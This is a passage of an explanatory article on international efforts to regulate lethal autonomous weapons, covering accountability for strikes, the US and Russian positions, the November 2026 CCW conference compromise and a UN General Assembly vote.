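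The accountability argument for meaningful human control is more persuasive about individuals than about states, which remain liable whether or not a person controls the weapon. It also depends on what counts as "meaningful". If a treaty accepted a hurried approval as control, there would be someone to prosecute, but it would be unfair to hold that person accountable.

A new treaty might not produce many convictions either. The 1996 mine protocol obliges states to punish people who, in breach of its rules, wilfully kill civilians or cause them serious injury. If states copied that clause into a protocol on autonomous weapons, the crew in the fuel depot example would still go free, because they did not wilfully kill anyone. States could close more of the gap by making it an offense to launch an autonomous weapon outside set limits, regardless of what it hits. This is the strongest practical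 case for new law, but the offense would have to cover careless launches as well as deliberate ones. The adopted elements do not seem to create any offense.

The UN human rights office has also raised concerns about accountability and about whether machines can make the complex judgments that the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres has called the weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. In 2023 he urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

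### The argument that existing law is enough

The United States also starts from the principle that machines can't be accountable. The Pentagon's law of war manual says that the law imposes duties on people, not on weapons, and that the person using a weapon may not delegate legal judgments to it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon must therefore decide whether the attack will be lawful, and cancel it if in doubt. On this view, there is no accountability gap for a treaty to fill, because a commander and that commander's state are accountable for every attack.

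The United States and Russia favor national guidelines over binding international rules, and the United States sought more flexibility in the September text, including on the exercise of human judgment, according to the Reuters report *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* in The Straits Times. The American guideline, Directive 3000.09, already allows that flexibility.

The American argument has the advantage of relying on duties that already apply, while a treaty would take years to write and join. Like the military lawyers' reply to the accountability gap, it is weakest when everyone was careful, because the commander has then fulfilled the duty to judge the attack before launch. It also assumes that states will investigate their own forces and publish their findings, which the Minab inquiry gives little reason to expect.

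Russia's position is similar but goes further. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that international law fully applies to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for additional bans or limits. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he also said that such weapons have big advantages and could reduce humanitarian harm. Ronald Arkin made roughly the same argument about robots and soldiers, but he supported a moratorium. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

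If the Ukrainian reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, the Russian position would let Russia decide for itself whether programming a drone to fly to a gas station counted as human control, and no other state could object to its choice. Allowing states some choice is reasonable, since a ship's defenses and a long-range drone need different kinds of supervision. But an international rule helps accountability mainly if someone outside the state can say that the state has broken it.

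### The November conference

By September, 76 states wanted to start negotiations. Seventy of them belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), more than half its membership. A year earlier, Brazil had made a similar call on behalf of 42 states. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objecting state can block the majority.

At the preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference, Austria warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing, while Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. China and the United Kingdom asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, although around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama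 Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relied on Reuters.

The conference began on November 16 and ended early on Saturday, November 21, with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that the states settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported. He expected the work to clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

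The choice of "develop" over "negotiate" matters less than the reactions to it suggested. States that agree to negotiate a protocol can still fail, and a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. The United States could have accepted "negotiate" and later stayed out. But "develop" lets a government take part for two years without admitting that new law is needed, so it can keep claiming that existing law is enough. It also leaves the group without an agreed goal. Delegates who may be drafting a set of good practices can be vague about what conduct is forbidden, which a treaty would have to state exactly. That vagueness is especially tempting on accountability.

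Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". All three assessments can be right. The states have moved from listing elements to preparing an instrument, which they had not managed in more than a decade of discussion, but they have put off the decision that matters most to supporters of a treaty.

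### The General Assembly's vote

The states that want a treaty have much more support in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews reported that the Red Cross counted 163 of the 193 UN members in support of the call. The Assembly's previous year's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had asked CCW members only to work toward completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

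Such resolutions are recommendations, so the vote neither obliges anyone to negotiate nor makes any commander answerable for a strike. It shows that a small minority is causing the deadlock in Geneva. Supporters could take the issue to the Assembly or hold their own conference, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia has said that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive.

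A treaty that did not need Russian or American consent could set stricter rules on control and make it an offense to launch a weapon outside them, but it would be unlikely to bind either country. The United States and Russia never joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine. The families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia would gain little from a treaty that Russia had not signed, although it might make it harder for Russia to buy parts or find partners for such drones in countries that had signed.
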